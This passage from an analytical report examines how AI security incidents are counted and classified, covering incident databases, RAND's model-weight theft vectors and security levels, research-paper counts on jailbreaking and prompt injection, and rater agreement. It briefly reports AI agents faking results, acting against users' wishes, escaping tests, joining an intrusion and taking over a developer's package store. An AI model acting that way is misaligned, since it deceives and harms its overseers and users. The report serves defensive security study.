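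The totals count different things. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report on the number of organisations OpenAI had notified. An incident can affect several organisations, and the same organisation can appear in more than one. METR had documented 44 incidents at several major developers, fewer than the 80 or more attributed to OpenAI alone. METR counts faked results and actions against users' wishes as well as escapes from tests, so the gap between these two totals doesn't directly measure secrecy.

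How a collection gets its entries also affects its size. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases in June 2024, including these five:

| Collection | Entries | Source of entries |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Over 1,000 | Research papers and news reports |
| AI Incident Database | 691 | Research papers and news reports |
| Huntr | Over 1,000 | Submissions, on ordinary security flaws |
| Survey by Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Anonymous reports, on AI security only |
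| AIRD | 4 | Submissions, on AI security only |

The first two collections are large partly because they include every kind of AI harm, from unfair decisions to deepfakes. Huntr runs a bug bounty, so people have a financial reason to submit reports. Few organisations seem to volunteer reports of attacks on their own AI systems when they get nothing in return. The counts are more than two years old and the databases have grown since, but the incentives are much the same.

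Collections built on news reports also favour incidents that journalists find interesting. The one-dollar Tahoe incident cost the dealership nothing, but it became one of the most famous chatbot failures because it is funny and fits in a screenshot. A shop that paid a hundred false claims for toasters would lose several thousand pounds and probably never appear in a newspaper. Famous companies also get more attention, so a long list of incidents at OpenAI may partly reflect how many reporters follow the company.

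The most basic problem is that incident counts don't show how much a system was used. Suppose the retailer finds 40 wrongful refunds in 100,000 conversations one year and 60 in 300,000 the next. The count rose by 50 per cent, but the rate fell from 0.04 to 0.02 per cent. The retailer can work this out from its own records, but people using a public database usually can't, because companies rarely publish how many conversations their systems handle.

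The Hugging Face intrusion is one of the few incidents for which the total number of agents is even roughly known. About 58 per cent of the agents that exchanged messages joined the attack. But METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments, so the 700 attackers were between 0.7 and 3.5 per cent of the total. Both percentages come from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and neither is an estimate for an assistant that handles refunds.

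## Expert estimates, surveys and checks on the classifications

Some outcomes are so rare or well hidden that there are almost no known cases to count. Theft of a leading model's parameters is the clearest example. RAND (2024) knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked, citing the LLaMA and Mistral leaks.

If ten developers each went three years without confirming a theft, that record would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 10 per cent per developer per year, or 20 per cent if developers notice only half of all thefts. That range is too wide to help much in setting a security budget, so people ask experts instead.

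Experts may also know about attacks that haven't been made public. Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, an estimate based only on published cases would be too low, though outsiders can't check the claim.

### RAND's list of ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments, and six worked in the security industry. The rest were two specialists in insider threats and four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers.

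From these interviews and published sources, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors. They normally required evidence that someone had used a vector successfully against a real system, not necessarily an AI system. They also accepted a vector if several experts said it had been used in secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
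|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in its encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the parameters |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Distillation |
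| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that has inside information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

Only five of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists are specific to AI, so a developer that studied only those would miss most of the list. RAND includes distillation because its study covers mimicking a model as well as copying it. It leaves out prompt injection unless the injected text leads to code running on a machine.

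### What the feasibility scores measure

RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes by their resources and abilities, from amateurs (OC1) to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Each vector has a score for each class, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score is roughly how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security.

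An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the parameters, even if several steps remain. A high score for password theft would therefore not mean that the attacker is likely to get the parameters. The score also depends on whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would take the risk. A low score for an armed break-in might mean that it would fail, or only that few attackers would try it.

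Brown and colleagues' calculation of how long a theft takes leaves out the chance that an intruder gains control of the server. RAND's scores can't supply that number, because RAND doesn't assign a particular probability to a score of 3 and its imagined victim is much less well defended than a leading developer ought to be.

Experts gave RAND initial ratings, then commented on tentative scores over several rounds and discussed them in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This finds mistakes efficiently, but a score that drew no comments may have had little scrutiny. People who see a tentative score may also keep their own estimates close to it.

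Because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, the final scores are the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred. They overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. A final score of 3 could reflect general agreement or a split between 1s and 5s. Opinions differed widely on side-channel attacks and on whether attackers have ready access to large numbers of software flaws unknown to the vendor. Experts agreed much more about ordinary hacking and the weaker classes of attacker. Most agreed that nobody really knew the answers for the AI-specific vectors.

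One author, Dan Lahav, was at the company Pattern Labs when the study came out. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* now describes him as the chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company. Security firms stand to gain if developers take the threat seriously, although RAND says gifts from its supporters paid for the study.

### The five security levels

RAND defines a security level for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below.

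| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts (OC2) | Parameters kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Restricted interfaces to the parameters; two independent layers of security |
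| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Confidential computing; limits on output rate built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Parameters stored on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

The feasibility scores helped to determine the security level to which each measure belongs. A defence against an attack vector generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest attacker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company could meet SL3 without considering them. Under this rule, the difference between 1 and 2 matters more than the difference between 3 and 4, although all the scores are rounded and approximate.

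SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks support this concern.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed on how many people should have access to the parameters. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

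Another dispute was over limits on how much data can leave a system that holds the parameters. Supporters thought such limits could work without hindering customers, while opponents thought they would be ineffective and would harm legitimate use. The later experiments on compression suggest that a limit has to be much tighter than the size of the parameter file implies.

### How developers compare with the levels now

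When RAND published its security levels in 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also considered confidential computing promising but not ready for production use. Both judgements may no longer hold in 2026.

RAND (2026) extends the framework to 44 vectors and to the theft of algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build and train better models. It tentatively suggests that most leading developers might already be implementing the lower-level measures, but this is weak evidence about any one company. Better evidence may be hard to get, because SL4 includes treating details of the security system as sensitive, which would give a developer that reached it good reason to publish less about its defences.

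Incidents give only indirect evidence. The takeover of OpenAI's package store by its own agents doesn't show which level the company is at, because the levels concern parameters, not software packages. But it suggests a gap in the framework, because RAND's examples of attackers are hackers, criminals, terrorists, employees and states, and don't include a model run by the developer itself.

Government security is also an unreliable benchmark. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

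### Difficulty and consequence scores from 2026

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, offers practical advice on AI systems of all kinds. It rates common attacks by how difficult they are and how much harm they do if they succeed. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) gives the criteria. An attack of low difficulty needs little skill and only readily available tools. One of moderate difficulty needs technical expertise, many queries or a lot of computing power. One of high difficulty needs advanced skills, deep access to the model and a way past strong defences.

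RAND's *Model Extraction* rates copying a model's behaviour through queries as low to moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. The experiments partly support the difficulty rating, since distillation uses the model's ordinary answers and needs no break-in. However, the rating assumes no safeguards such as query limits. Anthropic reported campaigns that needed millions of exchanges, so "moderate" seems more accurate for attacks on a leading developer, even by the guide's own criteria.

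The "high" consequence rating is harder to assess, because distilled copies are usually much weaker than the original. The guide emphasises lost revenue and intellectual property, but its general definition of a high consequence mentions neither. That definition does include enabling further attacks, which a copy could do by letting an attacker practise on it before trying the original.

RAND's 2024 study lists model extraction and distillation as separate vectors, whereas the 2026 guide describes distillation under the heading of model extraction. Comparing the two publications by their headings would therefore mean comparing different attacks.

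RAND's *Model Manipulation* rates tampering with a model as moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. It attributes the moderate rating partly to the growth of public model libraries with weak checks on where models come from. The malicious models on Hugging Face support that explanation by showing that attackers can publish harmful files. However, those files ran hidden code, so they don't show how hard it is to make a model misbehave unnoticed by altering its parameters.

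RAND's *Input Extraction* rates both difficulty and consequence as moderate to high. The harms include revealing that a particular person's data was in a dataset, as in the earlier example of a clinic's patients. None of the nine well-known incidents discussed earlier was of this kind, but that is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a victim might never find out about one.

None of the guide's six attack types specifically covers exhausting a service. A retailer that ranked its risks using only these six could easily overlook one of the cheapest attacks.

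### What researchers study

Iyer and colleagues counted how many of their 932 research papers mentioned each category of attack, which gives another indirect measure of concern. A paper can appear in more than one row. Decoding manipulation means interfering with how a model chooses its tokens.

| Category | Papers | Distinct attacks | Attacks judged new | New attacks as a share of mentions | New attacks as a share of distinct attacks |
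|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | 1,350 | 628 | 21.9% | 47% |
| Prompt injection | 192 | 267 | 148 | 31.4% | 55% |
| Information disclosure | 55 | 84 | 40 | 39.6% | 48% |
| Service disruption | 49 | 103 | 46 | 34.3% | 45% |
| Decoding manipulation | 44 | 62 | 34 | 41.5% | 55% |

Jailbreaking appeared in more than 14 times as many papers as service disruption, probably in part because researchers can test a jailbreak with an ordinary account, while measuring delays to other customers requires control of a server. But the balance is changing. Attacks that bypass safety training fell from 92 per cent of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74 per cent in the first half of 2026, while those that hijack systems and tools rose from 5 to 16 per cent.

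Iyer and colleagues argue that service disruption is expanding rapidly because many of its attacks are new. But their novelty rate divides new attacks by all mentions, so repeated mentions of famous attacks lower it, and jailbreaking has many famous attacks. When new attacks are measured as a share of distinct attacks, service disruption has the lowest novelty rate of the five categories, although the differences are small.

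The papers came from a database kept by Promptfoo, which does not publish formal criteria for including them. To check its coverage, Iyer and colleagues looked at the papers cited by an independent survey. The database contained only eight of the 26 that were within its scope. If it over-represents popular subjects such as jailbreaking, the other subjects are probably less rare than their counts suggest. Iyer and colleagues argue the opposite, that such a bias would mean the neglected subjects are even more neglected than the counts suggest.

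The study also excludes training-time attacks and attacks that need access to the parameters, so it can't show how much attention researchers give to data poisoning or to copying the parameter file.

### What practitioners report

Counts of papers don't show which threats companies face. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which Grosse and colleagues asked 271 industrial practitioners how they used AI. It found that research often assumes attackers have more access than they would in practice. The survey was academic, but it predates most of the agents discussed here.

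Smith and Ingram's review of the threats similarly concludes that many academic attacks are remote from real operations and that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical. The best-documented incidents, including the theft of Drift's login tokens, fit this view. The finding that visitors to the decoy servers rarely asked for harmful content also fits, although activity on open servers is a poor guide to what people try against a commercial chatbot.

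Surveys by security companies need more caution. Chang and colleagues at Cisco report that only 29 per cent of companies consider themselves fully equipped to deal with AI threats, but Cisco sells security products and has a commercial interest in that finding. The figure also measures companies' confidence rather than attacks or losses. "Fully equipped" is a demanding standard, and a careful security manager at a well-protected company might say no while a careless manager says yes.

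A more useful survey would ask how often each of the four outcomes had occurred in the past year and how many conversations the system had handled. It would also need to ask whether the company could have detected each outcome, because companies that keep no logs would otherwise appear to be the safest.

### Whether two people choose the same class

All these comparisons assume that people use the categories consistently. Iyer and colleagues tested this for their own scheme by having 115 attacks independently classified twice. The two classifications agreed on both target and technique for 86.1 per cent of the attacks.

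Some agreement happens by chance, especially when one class is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two employees each label 90 per cent of the retailer's incidents as undesired behaviour and the rest as service disruption. If they assigned those labels at random in the same proportions, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of incidents. If they agree on 86 per cent, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

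Iyer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70, which is fairly good. This kappa applies to the detailed list of 507 attack types, while the 86.1 per cent applies to the 24 broader combinations, so the kappa is not the same figure corrected for chance agreement.

A second language model also reclassified 200 attacks. Its labels matched the first model's for 94.5 per cent of attacks on target, but for only 80.5 per cent on target and technique combined. The four targets (producing forbidden output, hijacking systems and tools, taking information and disrupting service) are fairly close to outcomes, so this modestly supports the idea that outcomes are easier to label than techniques. However, chance agreement on the target is also higher, because there are only four targets and most attacks have the same one.

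These tests used named attacks from research papers. Incident reports are harder to classify because they may leave out the cause or describe harm to several parties. *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, a 2024 conference paper by Pispa and Halunen, criticises MITRE's ATLAS because one vulnerability can enable several of its attack vectors, which makes a single clear classification difficult. The paper proposes recording the stage of the system's life, the property that fails and the degree of control the attacker gains. Pispa and Halunen tried this scheme on two known vulnerabilities, but their own trial can't show whether other people would apply it in the same way.

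*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security vendor Trend Micro, sorts 6,086 recorded AI vulnerabilities into subcategories whose counts add up to 8,204. The subcategories overlap by design, and each vulnerability belongs to about 1.35 of them on average. Two analysts who had to choose only one subcategory for a vulnerability could therefore reasonably disagree.

Converting one scheme into another is another source of disagreement, because someone else might fill in the earlier table of schemes and outcomes differently. AISI Japan renamed some attack types and added another in the second edition of its guide, so even successive editions of one guide need conversion. Alhajjar and colleagues write that the field still needs clear standards for classifying AI weaknesses.

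### How to test the four outcomes

Researchers could test the scheme directly by removing any existing labels from perhaps 200 incident reports and giving the reports to at least three people who had not helped to design it, such as a security engineer, a customer-service manager and a lawyer. Working separately, each person would answer yes, no or unclear for each outcome and each affected party, to allow for events like the Hugging Face intrusion.

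The organisers would then calculate kappa for each outcome, since good agreement on outages could hide poor agreement on unauthorised access. They would need to include extra cases of rare outcomes, because if only two of the 200 reports involved parameter leakage, they would learn almost nothing about agreement on that class. Where people disagreed, the organisers could clarify the definitions, but they would have to test the new wording on fresh incidents.

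The same people could first classify each incident from what the company knew on the first day, and then from the full investigation. If the labels rarely changed, that would support using outcomes in early reports.

To test a conversion between schemes, one group could classify the incidents under the OWASP list and translate the results into the four outcomes, while another group classified the same incidents directly under the four outcomes. If the translated labels matched the direct ones about as often as two people using the four outcomes matched each other, the conversion would add little error.
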